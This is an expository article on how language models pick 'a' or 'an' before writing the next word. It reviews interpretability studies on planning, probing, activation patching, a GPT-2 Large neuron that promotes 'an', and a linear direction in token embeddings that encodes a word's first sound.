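# How language models choose between "a" and "an" before the next word is written

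## Why must a language model look ahead to choose between "a" and "an"?

English uses the indefinite article "a" before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text from left to right in small pieces, so it has to write the article before the word that follows. Large models still choose the right article most of the time, which requires some information about a word they have not yet written. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a neural network computes its output, have looked for that information inside the models.

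The choice between "a" and "an" depends on how the next word is pronounced, and spelling is only a rough guide to pronunciation. "University" starts with a vowel letter but takes "a" because its first sound is "y", while "hour" takes "an" because its "h" is silent. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, separate such exceptions from ordinary words because they show whether a model has learned the sound or only the first letter. Sometimes the choice also depends on the speaker, since Americans write "an herb" and the British write "a herb".

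The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, which need not be the noun. *Shape Conditions and Phonological Context* (Asudeh and Klein, 2001) considers and rejects a grammar in which "an" simply selects a noun that begins with a vowel. On their account, the form depends on whatever comes immediately after the article, which is why we write "an apple" but "a ripe apple", and "a car" but "an old car". A model that has anticipated "apple" therefore also needs some idea of whether an adjective will come before it. "The coming word" will mean the word right after the article, whether or not it is a noun.

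### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Models differ in how they divide text into tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Short, frequent words usually get a token each, and "a" and "an" are single tokens in all three models that Kim and Lee studied in detail.

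Given the made-up prompt "What fell on Newton's head was", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. It does this at the article position, the last token before the article, which here is "was". Suppose it gives "an" 60 percent and "a" 25 percent, with the rest spread over "the", "not" and thousands of others. A separate step then picks one token. Greedy choice takes the most probable token, so it would pick "an" every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick "a" in about one run in four. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

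Whether an experiment uses greedy choice or sampling affects how its results should be read. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, score the model's next-token prediction on each article prompt and generate longer text greedily. A greedy score is the same whether "an" was slightly or much more probable than the alternatives. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, sample instead, drawing 50 completions per prompt in their poetry experiments and counting the outcomes.

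Each time the model runs, it has only its trained weights and the text so far. Kim and Lee contrast this with human speakers, who choose the article by the first sound of the word they are about to say. The model doesn't have that word yet, so Kim and Lee hypothesize that it predicts one.

A language model must look ahead to match how people use "a" and "an", though a weak model may well not manage it. Grammar alone doesn't require looking ahead, because a model could write "a", the more common form, whenever an article is due, and then find words that fit, such as "a ripe apple" or "a piece of fruit". But in training, the model must give high probability to the token that actually follows in human text. People write "an apple" far more often than they reword to avoid it, so a model that doesn't anticipate "apple" will lose some accuracy at every such "an". This pressure is mild, though.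 During training the model always receives the correct text up to the current point, a practice known as teacher forcing. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the incentive to plan, because a model that fails to predict "an" is given it one step later.

### What happens inside the model at the article position

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes that vector through a stack of layers. At each layer two components, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), compute something and add the result to the vector. Leaving out some rescaling steps, *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) gives the update at layer ℓ as

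$$h' = h^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\!\left(h^{(\ell-1)}\right), \qquad h^{(\ell)} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}(h').$$

The running vector *h* at a given token is called the residual stream. Each component only adds to this vector, so its value at any layer is the original token vector plus everything earlier components added to it. Experimenters can therefore read the stream at a chosen layer, replace it, or add a vector of their own, then let the rest of the computation run as usual.

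Attention moves information between tokens. At "was", it can retrieve what earlier layers computed at "Newton" and "head". It can draw only on the current token and earlier ones. This restriction is built into the model, so no information from the coming word itself can reach the position where the model chooses the article. The model must infer anything it represents there about "apple" from the text so far.

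The MLP works on one token at a time, and its hidden layer has thousands of units called neurons. As *Weight Patching* (2026) describes it, each neuron has a fixed output vector and an activation, which is a number that depends on the current state. The neuron multiplies the two and adds the product to the residual stream, so a neuron with zero activation adds nothing.

After the last layer comes the unembedding, which turns the final state into one score per vocabulary token. The score, or logit, for a token is essentially the dot product of the final state with a vector belonging to that token, so it is high when the two point in similar directions. A function called softmax then converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

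$$P(x) = \frac{e^{z_x}}{\sum_y e^{z_y}}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{P(\text{an})}{P(\text{a})} = e^{\,z_{\text{an}} - z_{\text{a}}}.$$

The second formula is useful here because it shows that the odds between the two articles depend only on the difference between their logits. In the Newton prompt, 60 percent for "an" against 25 percent for "a" corresponds to a logit difference of about 0.9. A difference of 3 would mean odds of 20 to 1. Since the final state is a sum, we can also calculate how much each component contributed to the difference. A neuron whose output vector is close to the vector for "an" raises the logit for "an" whenever it fires, and GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, has such a neuron.

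One can also apply the unembedding to the state at a middle layer and see which tokens rank highest, a method called the logit lens. Lincroft and colleagues warn that this is only an approximation, because later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

### Features, patching, ablation and steering

Hanna and Ameisen prefer to work with transcoders rather than the model's own neurons, because a neuron is seldom completely inactive and often activates for several unrelated reasons. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce one MLP's output from its input, using a much wider hidden layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Each unit is called a feature and ideally stands for one concept. Each transcoder for the Qwen-3 models in their study has 163,840 features. To work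 out what a feature stands for, they look at the texts that activate it most strongly and the vocabulary tokens whose logits it raises or lowers.

An "apple" feature would fire on texts about apples and raise the logit of "apple". If it is active at "was" in the Newton prompt, where nobody has mentioned an apple, it is a planned-word feature, meaning that it represents a word the model has not written yet.

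*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some of a model's activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input. The second prompt might be "What fell on the castaway's head was", which would likely continue with "a coconut". The experimenter saves the state at some layer and token of the Newton run, pastes it into the same place in the castaway run, and checks whether "an" becomes more likely relative to "a". If it does, the pasted state was enough to cause the change in that context. If nothing changes, the information that distinguishes the two prompts lies somewhere else.

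Ablation means removing a component and observing what the model does without it. In the simplest version, the experimenter sets the "apple" feature to zero. If the probability of "an" then falls, the feature was contributing to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, also lists versions that replace the original value with an average, a random value, or a value from another input. The last of these is the same as patching. If an ablation has no effect, the result is hard to interpret because other components may do the same job.

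Steering pushes the state in a chosen direction. In the usual form, which *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses, the experimenter multiplies a vector *v* by a strength α and adds the result to the residual stream. To build *v*, Maar and colleagues take the mean state over prompts that lead to one word and subtract the mean over prompts that lead to another. They then scale the difference by 1.5 and add it at a single token. If steering works, a vector that runs from "apple" to "coconut" should change the article from "an" to "a". Kim and Lee instead replace the state's component along one direction and leave the rest unchanged.

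### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen want to reserve the word "planning" for cases with causal evidence of it. For a model that has read *n* tokens, they set two conditions on an internal representation of a later token or concept *t*.

The first condition, forward planning, is that the representation causes the model to write *t* at position *n + k*, where *k* is greater than 1, so the next token does not count. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the model to write a context that licenses *t*, meaning earlier words that make *t* fit. In the Newton prompt, the article comes at *n + 1* and "apple" at *n + 2*, so this is the shortest plan the definition allows. The "apple" representation meets the first condition if it leads to "apple", and the second if it also leads to "an".

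Their example of forward planning without backward planning is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well have a representation of Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which would make this forward planning. But there is no backward planning, because the representation doesn't cause the model to write "is", which would have followed just as well without it. Representing a later word in advance is easy and probably widespread. Using it to choose the words before it is a further step, and the choice between "a" and "an" is one of the few places where a single short word shows whether a model has taken that step.

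Maar and colleagues use the same two terms more loosely. They define forward planning as creating, at an earlier position, representations that encode properties of a later "goal" token, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the tokens in between. One of their examples of backward planning is writing "an" in anticipation of "elephant". Only their further definition, of successful planning, requires the representations to causally affect the goal token. It also requires the tokens in between to make the goal more likely.

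The two sets of definitions agree on clear cases but differ in two ways. First, a state that encodes "apple" without ever influencing the output counts as forward planning for Maar and colleagues but not for Hanna and Ameisen. Second, the looser definition includes *properties* of the goal, so it would cover a state that encodes only "the coming word starts with a vowel" and no particular word. Such a state would be enough to get the article right. Whether it would meet the stricter definition depends on whether "something that starts with a vowel" counts as a concept, which the definition doesn't specify. From here on, "forward planning" and "backward planning" have the stricter, causal sense.

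### Why reading a word out of a model is not enough

The insistence on causes is a reaction to earlier work, much of which relied on probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a later word, from a model's internal state. If the probe succeeds, the state contains information about that property, but the model doesn't necessarily use that information.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that probes can detect information a model doesn't need for its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using either ordinary data or data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help. Then they probed both models for tense. For one of their architectures, the probe was right 82.9 percent of the time on the model trained on ordinary data and 82.8 percent on the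 other, where guessing would have given 50. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with, and training had not removed it.

Later words can also be readable from a model's state when no planning is involved. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which nobody would call planning. In a more realistic test, they gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt could often tell which of the four most common animals would appear, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer of Llama-3 8B. They then replaced the model's entire state at that token, in all layers, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. For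 every model they tried, the output switched to the second animal in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change. The test is not conclusive, because attention still had access to the first story and the model could have worked out the original animal again. But it does show that the animal readable at the end of the prompt did not determine the animal in the output.

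Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found the same gap in rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "fright", a probe at the line break predicted the second line's rhyme word much more accurately than probes at later positions did in Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the state at the line break with one from a different rhyme redirected up to 63 percent of completions in Gemma but almost none in the other two models, which still relied on the word "fright" itself. The probe alone would have suggested that all three models plan the rhyme at the line break. The 63 percent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has an uncertainty range of 48 to 78 percent, but the contrast with the other two models is clear.

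Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, consider two explanations for where such information comes from. A model may compute something at one token only because later tokens will need it, which they call pre-caching. Or, in the breadcrumbs explanation, what the model computes to predict the next token may also happen to help with later ones. To tell the two apart, they trained models so that errors at later tokens could not influence what the model learned to compute at earlier ones. Small GPT-2-type models performed only slightly worse when trained this way, which favours breadcrumbs, but at 2.8 billion parameters pre-caching was no longer negligible.

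Representing "apple" before writing the article helps a model predict "an". Because "an" is the very next token, ordinary next-token training rewards this representation directly, without any separate incentive to prepare for later tokens. The choice between "a" and "an" should therefore be one of the easiest places to find backward planning. For the same reason, finding it there is weak evidence that a model plans whole lines or paragraphs.

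Interventions at the article position can also mislead. By the last layers, the state at "was" contains the decision to write "an", whatever led to it. Copying that state into the castaway prompt will make the model write "an", but this shows only that the state contained the decision. To show backward planning, an experiment has to change the representation of the coming word and find that the article changes as a result.

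The importance of any such result depends on how common it is and on what the model has computed when it writes the article. The result may or may not appear in small models as well as large ones, in other languages, and for other words that have to agree with something later in the sentence. When the model writes "an", it may have already selected one coming word, such as "apple", and chosen the article to match, which would be commitment. Or it may still give some probability to each of "apple", "acorn", "branch" and "coconut", in which case "an" is a hedge, favored because the words that begin with a vowel have more total probability.

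## Does a single neuron produce "an"?

In 2023 Joseph Miller and Clement Neo found a neuron in GPT-2 Large that strongly promotes the token "an". The model, which dates from 2019, has 36 layers of 5,120 neurons each, or about 184,000 in total. In the abstract of *We Discovered An Neuron*, their entry for a 48-hour hackathon, they described the neuron as "largely responsible" for predicting the token. After extending the study, they wrote that they still had no full answer to how GPT-2 chooses between the articles.

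### The pear tree and the apple tree

Miller and Neo had trouble finding a prompt that made GPT-2 write "an", so they switched from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Large. Their final prompt was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...", which stops just before the article. GPT-2 Large gives "an" a 64 percent probability of coming next. Without the pear sentence, the model tends to continue with something other than an article, such as "up".

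For comparison, Miller and Neo changed "apple" to "lemon", which makes the model assign a higher probability to "a" than to "an". The prompts are otherwise identical, so any difference in the model's internal states comes from that word. They tracked the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a".

They first used the logit lens to measure this difference after each layer of the apple run. It was negative for about the first 30 layers, meaning that "a" was ahead, and then jumped in favor of "an" after the MLP in layer 31. In reply to a reader's question about the negative values, they guessed that the earlier layers mostly determine that an indefinite article should come next, and favor "a" because it is more common.

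Then they patched activations from the apple run into the lemon run, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the gap between the two prompts each patch closed. If Δ is the logit difference between "an" and "a", the measure is

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{lemon}}}{\Delta_{\text{apple}} - \Delta_{\text{lemon}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch made no difference, and a value of 1 means the model now responds to the lemon prompt as it does to the apple prompt. A negative value means the patch pushed the model further towards "a".

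The MLPs in layers 0 and 31 stood out. The layer 0 result is probably not informative. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who commented on the work, suspects that the layer 0 MLP in GPT-2 acts as an extension of the token embedding. If so, patching it amounts to changing the word "lemon" back to "apple", which would be expected to bring back "an". The layer 31 result is more interesting. Patching that MLP gave an *R* of 0.49, and when Miller and Neo patched its neurons one by one, neuron 892 alone gave 0.50.

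One neuron can do better than the whole layer that contains it because the layer's other neurons can have the opposite effect. Neurons in the same MLP don't feed into each other. Each adds its own output to the residual stream, so the effect of patching the layer is roughly the sum of the effects of patching each neuron. Restoring some neurons pushes the model towards "an", while restoring others pushes it towards "a". If patching neuron 892 closes 50 percent of the gap and patching the other 5,119 together widens it by 1 percent, patching the layer closes about 49 percent. The sum is only approximate because later layers respond nonlinearly to the combined change. Miller and Neo concluded that the rest of the layer was "entirely unhelpful". That is true of the other neurons' combined effect, but individual neurons could still have sizeable effects that cancel out.

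Closing half the gap is a large effect for one neuron, but the patched model may still write "a". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the logit difference is −3 for the lemon prompt and +1 for the apple prompt. Closing half the gap raises the lemon prompt's difference to −1, and the model still favors "a" by 2.7 to 1.

Patching layer 31 recovered only 49 percent of the gap, although the logit lens seemed to show that this layer was responsible for nearly all of the shift towards "an". Miller and Neo weren't sure why. They suggested that in the lemon run a later MLP, perhaps the one in layer 33, raises the logit of "a", and that patching layer 31 does little to change this. The two methods also measure different things. The logit lens shows how far layer 31 moves the apple run towards "an", while patching picks up only what layer 31 does differently in the two runs. If the layer also raised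 "an" a little in the lemon run, the logit lens result would include that shared amount and the patching result would not.

### Congruence between a neuron and a token

Why does this neuron promote "an"? Miller and Neo compared its output vector with the embedding of each token, which GPT-2 uses both to read the token in and to compute its logit at the end. They call the dot product of the two the congruence of neuron *i* with token *t*:

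$$c(i,t) = \mathbf{w}^{\,i}_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathbf{e}_t .$$

Leaving aside the final rescaling and anything that later layers do in response, a neuron with activation *a* changes the logit difference between the articles by

$$a\,\big[\,c(i,\text{an}) - c(i,\text{a})\,\big].$$

Neuron 892 has a much higher congruence with "an" than any other neuron in the model does. In effect, it adds the vector for "an" to the residual stream. The patching result alone didn't guarantee this, because a neuron could have had the same effect on the logit difference by lowering the logit of "a" or by causing a later neuron to raise the logit of "an".

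Some readers questioned the congruence measure. One asked why Miller and Neo hadn't divided by the length of the vectors, since a neuron with a long output vector could have low activations. They replied that the length matters because the dot product itself enters the logit. Under the formula, a neuron with high congruence can still contribute less than one with lower congruence and a higher activation. Congruence measures the effect a neuron would have on a token's logit if it fired, so we need separate evidence of when it fires.

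Miller and Neo got that evidence from ordinary text. In Neuroscope, Nanda's online tool that lists the texts on which each GPT-2 neuron is most active, the top examples for neuron 892 were all tokens followed by "an". But Neuroscope shows only the top 20, so they also ran the model on pile-10k, a varied sample of about 10 million tokens. They sorted all positions by the neuron's activation and calculated how often "an" was the model's top prediction at each level. The share rose with activation, though somewhat noisily, until at the highest levels "an" was always on top. (The model ranked "an" first only about 1,500 times in the whole sample, against some 12,000 actual occurrences.)

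This is good evidence that "an" is the model's top prediction when the neuron fires strongly. It is less clear whether the model can also produce "an" without it. A few other neurons have fairly high congruence with "an", and Miller and Neo thought the model might rely on those in some prompts. The obvious test would be to ablate neuron 892 across the sample and count how many "an" predictions remain, but they did not report doing this.

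The neuron is highly congruent with the lowercase "an" token that begins with a space, but it is also congruent with capitalized and spaceless versions. One reader pointed out that the lowercase token could in principle be the first piece of a longer word, such as "antagonistic", if the tokenizer splits the word there. Because the study counted tokens, a few of its "an" predictions may not have been articles.

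Miller and Neo then searched for similar neurons using only the model's weights. They first tried a neuron in layer 28 that had high congruence with "though", but it also predicted "however", so its activation was a poor guide to whether "though" would be the top prediction. They then looked for pairs in which a neuron and a token were each other's best match, and ranked the pairs by how much better each match was than the runner-up. In all of the top five pairs, the neuron's activation was strongly linked to the prediction of its token. The top pair matched a neuron in layer 33 with "i". So "an" isn't the only token with a largely dedicated neuron, though many tokens probably don't have one.

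### How does "apple" reach the neuron?

Neuron 892 adds "an" to the output, but something earlier in the model has to activate it after "apple" and not after "lemon". Miller and Neo patched the attention layers and found that layer 26 had a clear effect, which they took to mean that much of the information about "apple" reaches "picked" there. They didn't investigate attention much further. Attention could be carrying the identity of the fruit or only the fact that its name starts with a vowel, and the patching result would be the same either way.

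After a reader asked what feeds into these neurons, a follow-up analysis looked at their input weights, which determine which directions in the residual stream activate them. It measured how well the stream matched those weights at each layer. The match began to grow only at around layer 16, and no single layer accounted for the growth. Because layer 16 is well before layer 26, the early growth may mainly reflect the need for an indefinite article, which the apple and lemon prompts share.

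The match then rose sharply after the layer 31 MLP, which contains neuron 892, so the neuron's output is similar to its own input. Its input weights are also close to the vector for "an", though less close than its output weights. Miller and Neo suggested that it is at least partly a "signal boosting" neuron, which responds to an existing signal for "an" and strengthens it. The logit lens result is compatible with this, because the residual stream can contain some signal for "an" while "a" still has the higher logit.

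If this is right, earlier layers have largely determined that "an" is appropriate before neuron 892 fires, so patching the neuron mostly transfers their result.

The choice of prompt also limits the conclusions. In the prompt about Newton, the model would have to come up with "apple" by itself. Here "apple" is already in the text, and the pear sentence has shown that the speaker picks the fruit named after the tree, so the model could anticipate "apple" by copying it. It might not even need to represent "apple" as the coming word, because early layers could attach something like "takes *an*" to the token "apple", and attention could carry only that to "picked".

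The study doesn't show backward planning, because Miller and Neo changed a word in the prompt and activations that depend on it, but never changed a representation of the coming word separately from the choice of article. Hanna and Ameisen's work on planned-word features addresses the link between the coming word and the article more directly.

### Attention heads that activate next-token neurons

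In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) later looked for the attention heads that activate neurons like this one, which they call next-token neurons. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each of which retrieves its own information.

The researchers scored each neuron by its highest congruence with any token and kept the top 40 in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. These layers, which include layer 31, contain most of the best-matching neurons. For each neuron, they searched 10,000 texts for the 20 that activated it most. They then cut words from the start of each text as long as the neuron kept at least 80 percent of its activation, which left short prompts that still contained whatever the neuron was responding to.

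To find the responsible heads, they computed a head attribution score, which is the dot product of a head's output **h** with the neuron's input weights:

$$A = \mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} .$$

A head in a later layer than the neuron scores zero, because its output can't reach the neuron. They counted a head as active on a prompt if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average. They then focused on heads that were active on between a quarter and three quarters of a neuron's prompts, so that they could compare the prompts where a head was active with those where it wasn't.

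One head activated the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". For "number", one head activated the neuron in rankings, as in "debuted at number one", and another activated it in identification, as in "passport number". So the same neuron can produce its token in several contexts, with different heads activating it in each.

GPT-4 wrote a description of when each head was active, then used it to classify new prompts. The average accuracy score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, where guessing would give about 0.5, so the clear examples are not typical. The score was low partly because GPT-4 failed to recognize heads that respond to a repeated phrase. Next-token neurons still gave better results than random neurons from the same layers. The method also beat the random baseline in smaller GPT-2 models and in two models from Pythia, a family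 of open models built for research.

As a check, Neo and colleagues set individual heads to zero. The probability of the associated token fell more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it wasn't. The difference was statistically clear in all three sizes of GPT-2 they tested, but the drops were small compared with the original probabilities. Neo and colleagues suggest that other heads may do the same job, or take over when one is missing. Setting a head to zero also removes everything it contributes, including whatever reaches the output without passing through the neuron. The test therefore confirms that the heads help to predict the token, but it is weaker evidence that they do so through the neuron.

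This makes it plausible that one head activates the "an" neuron after "apple tree" and others activate it in different contexts. But "an" could be harder to trace than "as" for two reasons. The cue for "as" is already in the text, in words such as "as early", while the cue for "an" is often a word the model hasn't written yet. The head attribution score also measures only what a head supplies directly to a neuron. Suppose a head in layer 26 brings "apple" to the article position, and the MLPs between there and layer 31 convert it into "starts with a vowel". That head could get a low score even though the model wouldn't write "an" without it.

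### Are single neurons meaningful units?

When Miller and Neo published their result, many researchers doubted that single neurons were worth studying and were turning to learned features instead. Several groups have recently argued that these doubts were overstated.

Arora, Wu and colleagues at the research lab Transluce studied a grammatical choice similar to "a" against "an" in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Given "The athlete that the managers", a model should prefer "like" to "likes". They looked for the smallest set of neurons that preserves this preference in Llama 3.1 8B when every other neuron is held at its average activation. With a good method for ranking the neurons, about 200 were enough to preserve it almost perfectly, which was about as few as they needed with learned features. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, in part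 because those comparisons used the MLP's combined output, which mixes the individual neurons' contributions together.

Two hundred neurons is a tiny share of the roughly 459,000 in that model, but still many more than one. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token, so the number includes the neurons that register the plural "managers" as well as those that promote "like" at the end. A full account of "an" would presumably also need neurons across several layers, with something like neuron 892 near the end. An important difference is that the verb agrees with a noun the model has already read, while "an" depends on a word it has not yet written.

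The most direct support for token-producing neurons comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They judge neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what makes them fire. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics seem unrelated if you look only at the inputs, and an automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John", but the neuron's role is obvious from its output. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

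An "an" neuron is an even stronger case for looking at outputs, because the texts that come before "an" can be about anything but share the word that follows. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire describes a similar mistake. A neuron for the Titanic appeared to have unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that "boat" came next. The analysis tool had missed this because it only considered the preceding text.

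Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This supports using congruence, which compares a neuron in the middle of the model with vectors that the model uses at the end. In their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), they interpret each neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning a fixed push that the model applies in certain contexts. Neuron 892 fits this description well, with the vector for "an" as the push.

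But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If the choice of article works similarly, ablating one "an" neuron might make little difference, even in a model where that neuron normally contributes a lot.

Researchers still disagree about how far these results generalize. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as one job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper on a different Qwen model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations to zero at each step, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

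The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. These counts cover everything a model does at a token, and choosing an article is only a small part of that. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a current model would rely on one neuron for this choice just because GPT-2 Large did.

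Superposition is the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks this happens in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. That would fit Miller and Neo's finding. GPT-2 Large has about 50,000 token vectors in a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions, so the vectors have to overlap, but a single neuron can still specialize in adding one of them.

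Anyone looking for an "an" neuron in a newer model would also have to adapt the method. In Llama and Qwen models, a neuron can have a large negative activation and so add the opposite of its output vector, as the "John" neuron does. A search for the highest congruence, as in GPT-2, would probably miss a neuron that promotes "an" when its activation is negative, because its output vector points away from "an".

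## How does the model know what sound the next word begins with?

The "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large relies on earlier layers to distinguish words that take "an" from words that take "a". But a model trained only on text never receives the sound of a word. It doesn't receive the letters of "apple" either, because a token is an entry number in the vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up a fixed vector, called the embedding.

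The most direct clue to a word's first sound is the article in front of it. People write "an apple" and "an hour", but "a banana" and "a university". To predict what follows "an", a model has to raise the logits of "apple" and "hour" and lower those of "banana" and "university". Each logit is a dot product with that token's vector, so the model can raise thousands of logits at once if the tokens' vectors share a component along one direction. In the three models that Kim and Lee studied in detail, as in GPT-2, these vectors are also the embeddings. Learning which words follow "an" could therefore give the embeddings a component that corresponds to the first sound.

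Spelling is another possible source, because embeddings contain information about letters. In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) trained classifiers to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. The classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.94 with embeddings from the open model GPT-J, compared with 0.48 with random vectors. They think some of the letter information comes from grammar, since about 85 percent of English adverbs contain a "y", compared with about 12 percent of all words. Some may also come from inconsistent tokenization. GPT tokenizers keep "dictionary" as one token after a space but split it into "d" and "ictionary" without one, and information about the letters helps the model connect the two forms.

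First letters are especially easy to read from GPT-J's token embeddings. In *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J*, MW and JB found one direction per letter and identified a token's first letter correctly about 98.7 percent of the time by choosing the direction closest to its embedding. However, *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that a linear classifier could not extract letters from embeddings. A model that had learned only first letters would choose the right article for nearly every word.

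### Training on ordinary words and testing on exceptions

Kim and Lee therefore used words with misleading spelling to test for sound in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1b-it. They based their sound labels on how people use the articles, counting the tokens that came right after "a" or "an" in up to 500,000 English Wikipedia pages. They kept a token if it occurred there at least 30 times and followed the same article at least 95 percent of the time. Tokens that followed "an" counted as vowel-initial and the others as consonant-initial. They also labelled each token by whether its first letter was a, e, i, o or u.

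The two labels agree for words like "apple" and "banana", and Kim and Lee trained their classifier only on these, about 9,000 tokens per model. They kept the exceptions, such as "hour", "heir", "one" and "university", for the test. These made up only about half a percent of the list, and a classifier that had learned the spelling rule would get all of them wrong.

The classifier was a logistic regression, which takes the dot product of an embedding with a vector of learned weights, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability. The weight vector, scaled to length 1, gives a direction **d** in embedding space, and the classifier labels words with a large component along **d** as vowel-initial. It was right about all 41 exceptions for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma. It missed "heir" and "honors" in Qwen, and in Gemma the fragment "hei", which presumably begins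 words such as "heiress".

About 29 of the 41 exceptions take "a", so always guessing "consonant" would get those right. The classifier did far better. The exceptions are not fully independent tests, since English has only a few families of words with a silent "h", but the result still rules out a classifier that looks only at the first letter.

It is less clear that **d** encodes a sound. "Hour" has the label "vowel-initial" because people write "an hour", so **d** may instead encode whether a word takes "an". In English the two properties almost coincide, and this test can't separate them. Kim and Lee acknowledge that usage is an imperfect stand-in for pronunciation and that some of their labels may be wrong. Their filters also tend to remove words whose article varies between speakers, such as "herb". Because they kept only lowercase tokens, they left out acronyms such as "FBI" and "MRI",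 which would have added many more cases where spelling and sound conflict.

McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, used pronunciations from a dictionary instead. A linear classifier given the embeddings of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct predicted the correct sounds for about 96 percent of single-token words, compared with 42 percent when given random embeddings. This is better evidence that embeddings encode pronunciation, but the classifier predicted which sounds a word contains, and the choice of article depends only on the first sound.

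### What does "one-dimensional" mean here?

A model can encode the same property along several directions. *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced a method for removing information from embeddings, notes that after someone removes one classifier's direction, a new classifier can often still recover the property from what remains. Kim and Lee therefore removed **d** from every embedding **e**:

$$\mathbf{e}' = \mathbf{e} - (\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}.$$

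The dot product measures how far the embedding extends along **d**, and the formula subtracts that much. Afterwards, every word's embedding has a component of zero along **d**, and its components at right angles to **d** are unchanged. The researchers then trained a second classifier on the modified embeddings.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary words | Exceptions correct | Accuracy on ordinary words without **d** | Chance level |
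|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 99.89% | 41 of 41 | 40.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen | 99.85% | 39 of 41 | 38.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma | 99.93% | 49 of 50 | 51.7% | 56.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary words here means accuracy on words held out from training. Chance accuracy is above 50 percent because tokens that begin with a consonant outnumber those that begin with a vowel by about four to one. Kim and Lee estimated chance accuracy by shuffling the labels 200 times and retraining the second classifier each time.

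"One-dimensional" means that a single number per word, its component along **d**, is enough to separate the two groups, and that classifiers trained after this number was removed could not usefully separate them. The claim covers only the distinction that matters for "a" and "an", since the embeddings have more than a thousand dimensions. The direction is also stable. When Kim and Lee refitted it on 200 random resamples of the training words, the new directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the original, where 1 means identical.

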